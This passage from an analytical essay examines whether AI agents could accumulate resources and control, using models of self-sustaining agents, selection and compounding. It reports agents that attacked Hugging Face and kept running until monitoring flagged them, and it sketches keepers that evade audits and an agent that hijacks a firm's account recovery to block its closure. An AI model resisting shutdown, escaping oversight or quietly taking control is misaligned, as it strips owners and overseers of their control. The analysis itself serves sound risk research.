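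Expiry dates would also help researchers tell an instrumental tendency from neglect. When access lasts until somebody removes it, an agent that forgets to give up its key behaves the same way as one that wants to keep it. With an expiry date, the forgetful agent would lose access because it wouldn't ask for more time. Frequent requests to renew the most useful keys after the work was done would be much better evidence of such a tendency than any count of dormant agents. But a service that renews every credential automatically would hide the difference.

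## Agents that pay for themselves, and which agents last

A forgotten agent that is still running costs somebody money, which gives them a reason to look for it. If the agent paid its own bills, nobody would have that reason, and it could keep running after its owner lost interest. Whatever it had kept would stay useful for as long as it ran.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, without people taking any continuing part. It has four properties:

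- Operational independence: the agent uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a person supervising it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

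Persistence in this list is a stricter requirement than the Persistence premise. A forgotten key that still works is enough to meet the premise, but a self-sovereign agent has to survive the loss of the computer it runs on.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of increasing independence for AI agents. At level 1, where nearly all of today's agents are, a person supplies the accounts and computing power and can end the agent by stopping the program or cancelling its credentials. A level 2 agent earns enough to cover its costs, but the company that hosts it can still switch it off, however much money it has. A level 3 agent starts new copies of itself elsewhere faster than anyone takes them down. A level 4 agent can also adjust when platforms change their rules or defences.

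*Sovereign Agents* (February 2026), a paper on decentralised AI, also treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, but one that depends on the "infrastructural hardness" of the systems the agent runs on. According to the paper, responsibility for what such an agent does is spread over so many technical layers that ordinary oversight breaks down.

### Covering the cost of running

An agent pays for itself when its expected income over some period, such as a week, at least equals the cost of running it:

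E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Here R is revenue and E is its expected value. Inference is the computing needed to run the model, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose an agent costs €10 a day to run, earns either €20 or nothing each day with equal probability, and starts with €100. It breaks even on average, yet it has about a 60% chance of going broke within a year and is certain to go broke eventually. If it earned €20 on 55% of days, averaging €11 a day, its chance of ever going broke would fall to about 13%. An agent needs a surplus or a sponsor to last, so Qu and colleagues expect it to keep reserves.

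The earnings on record are small. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and brought in about $200 in revenue in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. The two systems are unrelated, but at that price the blogging agent would cost $168 a week to run. That is surprisingly close to break-even, with about $30 left for all other expenses.

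Agents have done worse on harder work. Qu and colleagues report that a leading agent had a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. The index dates from 2025, so that score is probably out of date. Qu and colleagues also note that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and cost together, which matters because an agent could finish a paid job and still lose money on it.

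ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* argues that the remaining gap is "procurement, not research". An agent needs to earn revenue, hold it in a wallet that only its own keys can open, buy computing power and copy itself, and somebody could buy or set up each of these capabilities today. But this list leaves out the ability to adapt. Qu and colleagues think agents are still bad at changing their own strategies without breaking what worked before, and that small errors build up over long jobs. So a company could probably assemble a self-sovereign agent now but would have trouble building one that stayed in business.

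Who owns the money matters for the Transfer premise. An agent can't easily open a bank account because it has no legal identity, so Qu and colleagues expect it to use a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the cryptographic key controls and no central authority can disable. Each copy of the agent could keep all its income in its own wallet, all the copies could share one wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer part of its surplus. Qu and colleagues think the arrangements that profit developers will probably come first. Much of the money would then belong to people, and a developer who emptied a shared wallet could cut off the copies' funds. Only the independent wallets would clearly increase the share that AI systems hold.

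### Copying faster than others can delete

Money doesn't protect an agent from a host that shuts it down. According to Qu and colleagues, a line of copies persists when

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

where λ(spawn) is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ(takedown) is the rate at which people remove them.

This condition doesn't guarantee survival either, because a small line of copies can die out by bad luck. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every 20 days and people remove each copy after 30 days. The number of copies then tends to grow. But if copies appear and disappear at random, a line that starts with one copy has a two-in-three chance of dying out (the removal rate divided by the copying rate). A line that starts with five has only a 13% chance. Defenders who act while there are few copies can therefore eliminate a line that they would probably fail to eliminate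 later.

### Persistent agents and sovereign agents

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, distinguishes two kinds of agent that escape human control. A persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could complete, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. The CNAS report, also called *Sovereign Agents*, is by Ben Hayum, with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, and appeared in the press in early November 2026. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes the danger as "agents that never stop".

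According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, the report lists seven capabilities. Two of them, keeping its own model and computing power running and revising its own goals, would make an agent minimally sovereign. The other five are acquiring resources, increasing its numbers, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

The blog's agent half-jokingly scored itself against the list. It had edited its own job description that week, adding a recovery procedure to the program that supervises it, and counted this as the smallest possible case of revising its goals. It didn't claim to sustain itself, since it runs on a server in someone's house and the owner pays the electricity bill. An ordinary agent can evidently meet some of the items trivially, so the list is informative only if each item has a threshold.

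Hayum classifies the agents that broke out of cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 as persistent. The best documented are the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. ITWeb points out that they earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but somebody else paid for every machine they used. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they continued inside OpenAI's own systems until its monitoring flagged them on 19 July. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* adds that their weights (the numbers that make up the model) never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. The agents also did not try to copy those weights or find replacement computers, both sensible steps for agents trying to survive.

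Stolen computing power makes it much easier for an agent to break even, because the victim pays, but it also gives the victim a reason to look for the agent. An agent that earns the money to run itself has to find customers, but nobody has the same reason to look for it.

CNAS describes three ways an agent could become sovereign, which Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* relays in Romanian:

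1. Someone tells the agent to survive.
2. Someone gives it a task so long or so difficult that it never ends.
3. The agent concludes that staying in existence is the best way to accomplish its task.

An agent told to survive needs no instrumental tendency, because survival is its assigned goal. An agent can also try to keep running because its task requires it, which is instrumental convergence applied to one task. Endless tasks are the most interesting case, because in the shutdown experiments models accepted shutdown once their work was done. An agent with a task such as "keep this company's sales growing" never finishes, so it would always have a reason to keep running. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to assign such tasks.

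Hyperdimensional also expects developers to build some of the four properties on purpose, since independent, adaptable agents are worth more to customers.

The most quoted sentence in Hayum's report, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon", leaves open whether any exist yet. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, the report's recommendations include secure test environments, liability for anyone who releases a sovereign agent, and stronger protection for identity checks and payments. Identity checks would directly affect the break-even condition, because an agent that can't receive payments or rent a server can't pay for itself.

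### What Conway claimed

The CNAS report cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, as an attempt to build such an agent. Its makers claimed to have created an AI that could secure the resources for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human help. If true, that would put it at level 3 or 4 on Qu and colleagues' scale, two months before they published their paper.

The people who made the claim had an obvious interest in it, and Novosti reports it without figures for income, running costs or surviving copies. Digi24 reports Hayum's own caveat that agents' capabilities were limited at the time, though they have advanced considerably since. The makers were therefore probably describing a design for a self-sustaining agent that was still far from working reliably.

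A long-running agent with plenty of money wouldn't show that agents can pay for themselves, because the money could have come from its owner rather than from customers. A fair test would subtract everything the owner put in, count only income from people who wanted the agent's work, and continue for months. It would also have to count the agents that went broke, because if a thousand people each launched an agent with some starting money and every agent gambled with it, a few would still look like successful businesses after a year.

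### Selection without strategy

Counting only the survivors gives a misleading picture of how good agents are at surviving, but the survivors are also the agents people have to live with. If some agents happen to keep more access than others and last a little longer because of it, they will make up a growing share of the population, even if none of them is trying to survive.

An agent that holds on to accounts and access could last longer for mundane reasons. If other programs have come to depend on its accounts, removing the agent risks breaking them, and most companies in the SANS survey already avoided replacing credentials out of that fear. Spare access might also let an agent keep working when one of its tools fails, while an agent without it would stop and be replaced.

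In an invented example, a population starts with half a million "tidy" agents, of which 10% disappear each month, and half a million "keepers", of which 8% disappear each month. None are replaced.

| Time | Tidy agents | Keepers | Keepers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| One year | 141,000 | 184,000 | 57% |
| Three years | 11,000 | 25,000 | 69% |

The keepers' share rises although no agent changes its behaviour. But after three years more than 96% of the agents are gone, so the keepers hold far less in total than they did at the start. Selection can increase the total only if new agents arrive, and the result then depends on what those agents are like.

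If companies replace every lost agent and choose tidy agents and keepers equally often, the keepers' share levels off at about 56%. The shares settle in the ratio of the average lifetimes, which are 12.5 months for keepers and ten for tidy agents. If each new agent is instead a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, the keepers' share reaches 69% after three years, as before, but the population stays at a million. After ten years the share is about 93%. Selection can therefore turn a small difference in lifetime into a large majority only if new agents inherit the traits of those that lasted.

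Agents could inherit traits in several ways. A company pleased with one agent might reuse its instructions, permissions and memory file for the next, and a level 3 agent would copy itself. But fresh instances of one model with the same instructions start out identical, so there are no differences for selection to act on until their files or access diverge. Selection acts mostly on differences between models, set-ups and accumulated notes.

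### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a general formula for this process in 1970. In its simplest form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait of an agent, and z̄ is its average in the population. An agent's fitness w is the number of agents it contributes to the next period, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. If fitness doesn't vary with the trait, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change z̄.

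In the example, let z be 1 for a keeper and 0 for a tidy agent, so that z̄ is the keepers' share. In the first month w is 0.92 for keepers and 0.90 for tidy agents, with an average of 0.91. The covariance is the average of w × z (0.46) minus the product of the averages of w and z (0.455), which is 0.005. Dividing by the average w of 0.91 gives 0.0055, so the keepers' share rises from 50% to about 50.5% in a month.

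The full equation has another term, E(w × Δz) / w̄, for changes in the trait between one period and the next, which matters here because people can alter agents without removing them. Suppose a clean-up program cancels the spare access of 2% of the surviving keepers each month, which turns them into tidy agents. This term is then about −0.010 in the first month, nearly twice the size of the gain from selection, so the keepers' share falls.

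The equation is an identity that holds for any population, so it gives no reason to expect the covariance to be positive for AI agents. That requires an argument about what lets agents survive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems have all three. He argues that competition will lead companies and armed forces to adopt whichever systems give them an advantage and drop those that hold them back. He concludes that "the most successful AI agents will likely have undesirable traits", such as a tendency to deceive others and gain power.

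This conclusion is much stronger than the one about keepers. The fact that agents with spare keys survive longer doesn't imply that deceptive agents do too. The conclusion also depends on competition leading people to choose systems that win in the short run, even though those systems serve them badly in the long run. But unlike most of the literature on instrumental convergence, neither his argument nor the example depends on agents reasoning about their own survival, so evidence that current agents are weak optimisers doesn't count against them.

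### People choose which agents to keep

The obvious reply is that people do the selecting. Developers decide which models to release, companies decide which agents to renew, and both have good reason to drop agents that ignore orders or hoard access. Animal breeding shows how powerful selection by people can be. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues let only the tamest silver foxes breed, and within a few decades they had foxes that sought out human company.

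AI developers can work much faster than fox breeders because they can retrain a model instead of waiting for offspring. Grok 4.6 is more obedient than Grok 4, and GPT-5.2 is more biased than GPT-5.1, which suggests that one new release can change more than years of slow selection, for better or worse. At the loss rates in the example, keepers would need about eight years to go from half of the population to nine tenths, and few models stay in use nearly that long. Only traits that carry over to the next model, such as habits recorded in memory files or permissions attached to an account, would have time to build up.

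People select agents for obedience, but they also keep agents they like or depend on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users were so attached to the older model that they protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o stayed available longer because its manner had made some people unwilling to lose it, even though it hadn't resisted being replaced.

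People can also select only on what they notice. Suppose a company has a million agents: 900,000 tidy ones, 90,000 keepers whose spare access shows up in audits, and 10,000 keepers whose access doesn't. Each month, 10% of the tidy agents disappear, as do 11% of the visible keepers, because auditors remove some of them, and 8% of the hidden keepers. Copies of the survivors replace them. After three years the visible keepers have fallen to about 61,000, and the company may reasonably think its audits are working, but the hidden keepers have grown to about 22,000. Better audits would solve this, as long as they look for access in new places.

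Often nobody chooses which agents keep running, as with the dormant agents that Arrakis found. Neglected agents last if they cause no trouble and cost too little to notice. A self-sovereign agent wouldn't need an owner to keep it running, but it would still need customers. They would stop paying it if it did bad work, but they might not care whether it would obey an order to stop.

Companies could check for this kind of selection using records they already hold, like the year of account data that Parisel analysed. They would list each agent's permissions at the start of the year, mark the ones it never used, and see which agents were still running at the end. They would then calculate the covariance between unused permissions and survival, which is the quantity in the Price equation. They would have to leave out permissions that an agent did use, because companies give useful agents more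 access and also keep them longer. They would also have to treat forgotten agents separately, because neglect preserves both the agent and its unused permissions, which could produce a positive covariance even if spare access did nothing to prolong an agent's life.

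## Compounding returns and preferential attachment

An agent that stays in operation can compound its gains by reinvesting them. If it spends some of what it earns from customers on extra computing power, it can take on more work the next month and earn more again. In preferential attachment, other parties give more new resources to whoever already has more. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds, for instance, may pick one that can already read its customer records, because the security team has approved that agent before. The agent gains another permission without having saved or spent anything.

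Money and computing credit can easily bring in more of the same, so the inflow rises with the amount held and the total need not level off. Stray keys seldom bring in more keys, and their number levels off when agents leave them at a steady rate.

### Reinvestment and returns

Over one period, a holding grows by

growth = return × fraction reinvested − losses

The return is what the holding earns in the period, as a percentage of its size. Losses include fees, theft, worn-out hardware and closed accounts.

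Suppose two agents each earn 10% per period on their holdings and lose nothing. The first reinvests 50% of its earnings, and the second, which has a slight tendency to accumulate, reinvests 52%. Their holdings grow by 5% and 5.2% per period. After 50 periods, the first has 11.5 times what it started with and the second has 12.6 times, so compounding has made both much richer, but the second agent's multiple is only about 10% higher.

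The lean matters more when growth is close to zero. If both agents also lose 5.1% of their holdings each period, one shrinks by 0.1% per period and the other grows by 0.1%. After a thousand periods, the first has about 37% of its original holdings and the second has 2.7 times what it started with. So a slight tendency can determine whether a holding survives, but only if returns and losses nearly balance.

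A gap in returns has a much larger effect. Say AI agents hold 0.1% of everything and people hold the rest, a ratio of 1 to 999. Each period, that ratio is multiplied by (1 + a)/(1 + h), where a and h are the growth rates of AI and human holdings. The AI share reaches half when the ratio has grown 999-fold, which takes

n = ln 999 / ln((1 + a)/(1 + h))

periods. If AI holdings grow at 5% and human holdings at 3%, n is about 359. At 25% and 5%, it is about 40. The share looks harmless for most of that time, since after 20 of the 40 periods it is still only about 3%.

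### How long a period lasts for software

If a period is a year, the share takes 359 years to reach half in the slow case and 40 years in the fast case. If it is a month, the figures are about 30 years and a little over three years. If it is a day, they are about a year and less than six weeks.

An AI agent can rent another server within minutes of receiving a payment, so it can reinvest far more often than a factory owner. But reinvesting often doesn't by itself make money grow fast. Money that earns 5% a year grows by 5.13% a year if its owner reinvests daily instead of annually. Growth depends more on how soon each euro spent comes back with a surplus. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, gives the example of an investor who owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes.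 At an interest rate of 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the capital as the other. At 100%, it takes one year.

The blogging agent from the previous section would take in about 19% more each week than it spent, if it cost as much to run as an unrelated model. If it reinvested all of the surplus and every new copy did equally well, the business would grow more than eight-thousandfold in a year. That won't happen, because the copies would be competing for the same readers. For an honest agent, the length of a compounding period probably depends on how quickly it can find new customers, which takes much longer than starting a copy.

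This kind of capital also loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value each year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for equipment in general. At that rate, an agent that owned its chips and reinvested half of its earnings would need a return of 60% a year just to keep its holdings from shrinking.

### When newcomers follow the crowd

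The economist Herbert Simon described the basic form of preferential attachment in a 1955 paper, *On a Class of Skew Distribution Functions*. In one of his examples, a text grows word by word. With a fixed probability α, the next word is new to the text. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, and each word's chance of being repeated is proportional to how often it has already appeared. This produces a few very common words and many rare ones.

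The same rule could describe customers choosing between AI agents. If one new customer in ten picks a new agent and the rest choose existing agents in proportion to how many customers each already has, the largest 1% of agents end up with about two thirds of all customers. If half of new customers pick a new agent, the largest 1% end up with about 14%.

In 1999, Barabási and Albert applied a similar rule to networks in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. The 2024 review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* places their model in the tradition of Simon's. Their network starts with a few points. At each step a new point arrives and makes m links to existing points, and its chance of linking to a given point is that point's share of all the links so far. In the long run, the proportion of points with k links is 2m²/k³, so points with twice as many links are an eighth as common.

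Points that join early have a large advantage in this model. On average, a point that joined at step t₀ has m√(t/t₀) links by step t. After 10,000 steps, a point that joined at step 1 would have ten times as many links as one that joined at step 100, though they differ only in when they joined. Barabási and Albert also ran a version in which newcomers linked to existing points at random. Highly connected points practically disappeared, so the concentration depended on the preference for popular points.

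However, a very unequal network may have come about through something other than preferential attachment. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* notes that researchers often treat the inequality itself as evidence of the mechanism.

### Why the group's share stays the same

Inequality between individual holders is separate from the balance between AI agents and people, as a model called Pólya's urn illustrates. The urn starts with one black ball, representing AI holdings, and 99 red ones, representing human holdings. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw has a 1 in 100 chance of being black, so after one round an average of 1.01 of the 101 balls are black, which is still 1%. The same calculation applies to every round, so the expected black share stays at 1%.

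The actual share does move, and early luck matters. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the classic result that, in an urn starting with one ball of each colour, the share settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With one black ball and 99 red ones, the black share ends below 1% about 63% of the time and above 5% less than 1% of the time. If the urn starts with 10,000 black balls out of a million, luck hardly matters, and the share almost certainly ends between 0.97% and 1.03%.

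If each ball initially belongs to a different agent or person, some owners finish with far more than others, even though the two groups keep their shares. This matters for the Pooling premise because if one agent ends up with most of what AI agents hold, it doesn't need the others' cooperation to use it.

However, a group's share can rise through new entrants. Suppose 10% of new resources go to newcomers, half of it to AI agents, and the other 90% follow the proportional rule. If AI agents start with 1% of the total, their expected share reaches about 25% by the time the total has grown a thousandfold. This requires no instrumental tendency, because people decide how many newcomers are AI agents.

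### A five per cent advantage

If each unit of resources that AI agents hold attracts 5% more new resources than each unit people hold, AI holdings grow by 1.05% whenever human holdings grow by 1%. AI holdings therefore grow as human holdings to the power 1.05. While human holdings increase a thousandfold, AI holdings increase about 1,400-fold, and an AI share of 1% becomes about 1.4%. For the share to reach half, human holdings would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, far beyond any realistic growth.

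Compounding follows the same mathematics, with an exponent roughly equal to the ratio of the two growth rates. The agent that reinvested 52% instead of 50% had an advantage of about 4%, slightly smaller than the one in this example. Growth rates of 5% and 3% give an exponent of about 1.65, and rates of 25% and 5% give about 4.6. An advantage of a few per cent is therefore too small to matter in the foreseeable future, whether it comes from reinvestment or from other people's choices.

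### When one holder runs away with everything

The urn treats a holder's appeal as proportional to its size. If appeal grows faster than size, one holder eventually takes everything new. Let W(k) be the weight of a holder with k units, so that its chance of getting the next unit is its weight divided by everybody's combined weight. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns* gives the condition for a runaway leader, which is that the sum

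1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + …

is finite. In that case, from some point on, a single holder gets every new unit.

The proof, which the paper credits to Herman Rubin, gives each holder its own clock, so that a holder with k units waits 1/W(k) on average for the next one. If these waits add up to a finite time, a holder can collect infinitely many units in that time, and the first to do so leaves the others with what they had. When weight is proportional to size, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so no holder takes over. One does take over when weight is the square of size, because the sum is then about 1.64. Even k to the power 1.1 is enough, though the takeover may then take extremely long.

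This kind of growth favours large blocks. Suppose each holder's chance of getting the next unit is proportional to the square of its holdings, and one agent holds 100 units while 9,900 people hold one each. The agent's square is 10,000 and the people's squares add up to 9,900, so the agent gets about half of all new units, although it holds only 1% of the existing ones. If 100 agents hold one unit each instead, they get 1% of new units between them. And if a single human company holds 99 units and an agent holds one, the agent's chance of getting the next unit is about one in ten thousand. Large companies currently hold far more than any AI agent, so a runaway leader would most likely be one of them.

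There are some reasons to expect returns to rise with size. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that large American university endowments earned higher returns than small ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. They also point out that fast-growing private companies are mostly open only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

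### Markets and networks of AI agents

Researchers have recently let populations of language-model agents earn, trade and talk with one another. The outcomes range from almost no wealth changing hands to one agent taking nearly all of it.

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in charge of a simulated economy modelled on the real geography of Pokhara Lakeside, Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks, and no money could enter or leave. The money soon largely stopped circulating. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, those 20 still had 96.7% of it 311 time steps later. The distribution of wealth also hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.964 over two simulated weeks.

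An agent that holds on to money without using it reinvests almost nothing, so its holdings don't compound. A tendency to keep things can therefore slow accumulation, although the argument from small tendencies usually treats it as a first step towards accumulation. The economy that Regmi and colleagues simulated had a fixed amount of money, so it couldn't show growth in the total. Replacing the model behind the agents changed every outcome they measured, while deleting the agents' memories made no detectable difference.

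A betting market produced the opposite result. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents bet into a common pool for 40 rounds, and each round's winners shared the pool. The agent with the most accurate information ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in every run. If all the agents started with equal stakes, the leader's wealth relative to the others' must have grown by at least 19% per round on average. Better information was enough to produce this gap, without the leader wanting money more than its rivals did. In the same study, copies of an agent with identical information finished with unequal wealth, so a population of clones may not stay equal.

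So far, language-model agents don't seem to be especially good traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested them in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that prices converged less well on the competitive level than in markets with human traders. Prices away from that level leave profits for anyone who notices, but the study gives no reason to think AI agents would be the ones to notice.

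Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened early in 2026, where agents accumulate attention instead of money. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a limited set of agents received most of the attention and that a small group started an exceptionally large number of interactions. Preferential attachment would produce this pattern. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which analysed 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments up to 8 February 2026, found no agents that stayed at the centre of the network from day to day. In the model of Barabási and Albert, the early leaders would have kept their advantage. Perhaps the period was too short for lasting leaders to appear, or perhaps attention doesn't carry over from one day to the next as money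 does.

### Returns to AI capital

Economists have debated a much larger version of the same process, in which machines do nearly all work. Trammell and Patel start from the claim that inequality due to capital has corrected itself in the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as tools and machines accumulate, their returns fall and wages rise. Trammell and Patel argue that this correction stops once machines can do every job, because more machines can be put to use without more workers. Almost all income would then go to the owners of the machines.

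Even that would not make inequality grow for ever. If everybody faced the same taxes, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. In their account, it keeps growing because the richest save a larger fraction and earn higher returns, and the growth rule multiplies the two. Restrepo (2025) similarly finds that if computing can do all economically valuable work, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power and labour's share of income falls to zero.

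In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always exceed what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, plus the cost of replacing what wears out. Land or energy could eventually push returns below that level. Rapid progress also makes last year's AI obsolete, so the same improvement that lets machines replace workers makes them more expensive to own. The share might then stop at 60% or 70%. For AI agents that own hardware, rapid progress would therefore tend to raise returns and losses together.

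People might also keep some income because others want things made by people. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild taste for human musicians or athletes could in theory drive labour's share of income towards 100%, since people stay scarce while machine-made goods become plentiful. But he expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because other things will stay scarce too and a listener who spends an hour at a human concert gives up an hour of some better machine-made entertainment.

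### Owning and controlling

Trammell and Patel's essay assumes that people own the machines, so the extreme inequality it describes is between people. Critics focused on this assumption. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi argues that the best returns would go to AI systems that somebody has directly or indirectly instructed to seek them, so these systems would end up with all the capital if the law let them own it, and would find it very hard to do business if it didn't. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* asks economists to state whether AI systems own capital in their models, and observes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company. This gives people reason to feel insecure about their property, but a company could delete an AI agent's row just as easily.

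The most detailed argument that ownership would pass to AI systems is in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024). Investors can't predict exactly what a new business will earn, so they can't claim all of its profit in advance, and some of the value goes to the AI agents that do the work. Beren holds that losing even 1% per round shrinks the original owners' share geometrically. If they lose 1% of everything they own each round, their share falls to half after 69 rounds. But it seems more natural to apply the loss only to newly created value. If their wealth grows by 5% per round and 1% of that growth goes to the agents, the owners keep more than half for about 1,450 rounds.

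Beren thinks incumbents have historically captured far less than 99% of new value, and probably less than half. If half of their returns leaked to newcomers each round, at 5% growth, the incumbents' share would fall to half after 29 rounds. Most of the newcomers in the past were other people, though, such as the factory owners who overtook the landed aristocracy. The leak to AI agents depends on how much they can keep for themselves, and Beren concedes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build agents that work for themselves. Beren also expects people to become richer even as their share shrinks.

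An agent can also control wealth without owning any. Suppose an agent invests a pension fund's money and earns 25% per period, while all other money grows at 5%. If the fund starts with 0.1% of all money, the agent controls half of all money after 40 periods, though the savers still own the whole fund and may be very happy with the returns. The savers are like shareholders, who, as Beren points out, own a company but know much less about it than its managers do and can usually prevent only the worst abuses. Beren thinks owners could lose control long before they lose ownership.

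### What a slight tendency adds

An instrumental tendency can make AI agents' holdings grow faster by leading the agents to reinvest more of their earnings or by reducing their losses. Their rate of return depends mainly on capability, information and size, and speed shortens the period over which returns compound. To compare these effects, suppose people earn 10% per period, reinvest half of it and lose nothing, so their holdings grow by 5% per period. AI agents again start with a share of 0.1%.

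| What AI agents do | Growth of AI holdings per period | Periods until they hold half |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 10%, reinvest 52% | 5.2% | about 3,600 |
| Earn 10%, reinvest everything | 10% | about 150 |
| Earn 50%, reinvest half | 25% | about 40 |
| Earn 50%, reinvest 52% | 26% | about 38 |

The slight tendency alone takes 3,600 periods. Agents that reinvested everything, which is more than a slight tendency, would still need nearly four times as long as agents that earned 50% and saved no more than people do. A large shift would therefore come mostly from capability, and it could happen even if the agents had no interest in accumulating anything, as long as their owners kept reinvesting.

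Greater capability also makes the tendency more effective. Two extra percentage points of reinvestment add 0.2 points to growth at a 10% return and a full point at a 50% return. If returns reach that level, a tendency too small to notice in today's agents would add five times as much to their successors' growth, although the returns would still account for nearly all of the difference between AI and human holdings.

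Whether the tendency can affect reinvestment depends on who owns the earnings. An agent that owns its earnings chooses how much to reinvest. An agent that runs a business for somebody else can only recommend an amount, but owners often follow the manager's advice. An agent that leans towards a bigger budget could then make a plausible case for keeping 52% of the profit in the business this year instead of 50%, and the owner would probably find nothing wrong with it. If the owner withdraws all the profit every month, the business doesn't compound, however good the agent's returns are.

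## Control that agents take and control that people give them

If an owner follows an agent's advice to keep 52% of the profit in the business instead of 50%, the owner has a little less to spend and the agent has a little more to manage. It is hard to say whether the agent took that control or the owner gave it. The difference matters for the Transfer premise, which holds that AI agents gain at people's expense.

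### When an agent's gain is a person's loss

The simplest case of a loss involves a fixed budget. Suppose a company has a computing budget of €1 million a year, and its agents use 2% of it beyond what their tasks need. The staff then have €20,000 less for everything else.

In a shared queue, the loss depends on how busy the system is. Suppose people and agents send jobs to the same computers, and the agents submit enough unnecessary jobs to raise the total load by 1%. If jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a standard formula gives an average time from submission to completion proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of capacity in use. The unnecessary jobs lengthen that time by about 1% if the system was at 50% of capacity, and by about 23% if it was at 95%. A slight tendency can therefore cause almost no delay for years, then cause long delays once the system fills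 up.

Besides money or time, people can also lose the power to end an arrangement. Suppose an agent manages a firm's account with a cloud provider and changes the recovery address to a mailbox that only the agent reads. The firm can still use everything in the account, but if it tries to close the account, the provider sends the confirmation message to the agent. The firm then can't close the account on its own, at least until someone persuades the provider to help.

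An agent can gain resources without making its owner worse off, though. Suppose an agent uses €100 of computing to find customers worth €1,000 to its owner. The owner is €900 better off, and the agent holds nothing when it finishes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, observes that people who own companies run by AI systems won't naturally let those systems use company assets for the systems' own purposes. But owners can only object to what they notice. If the agent had also spent €20 on computing it didn't need, the owner would still be €880 ahead and would probably be pleased with it.

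### Losing influence without a power grab

People can also lose control when no agent is trying to gain any. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that improving AI could cost people their influence over the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking". Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and governments serve people tolerably well. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems also can't function without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
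2. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most of this work, and companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind.
3. As these systems need people less, people have less hold over them. A strike can't stop a factory that runs without workers.
4. AI systems also become better than people at pursuing whatever markets and politics reward, including things that harm people.
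5. A loss of influence in one area weakens people's position in the others.
6. In the end, people can't command enough resources or influence to steer their future, and perhaps not even enough to survive.

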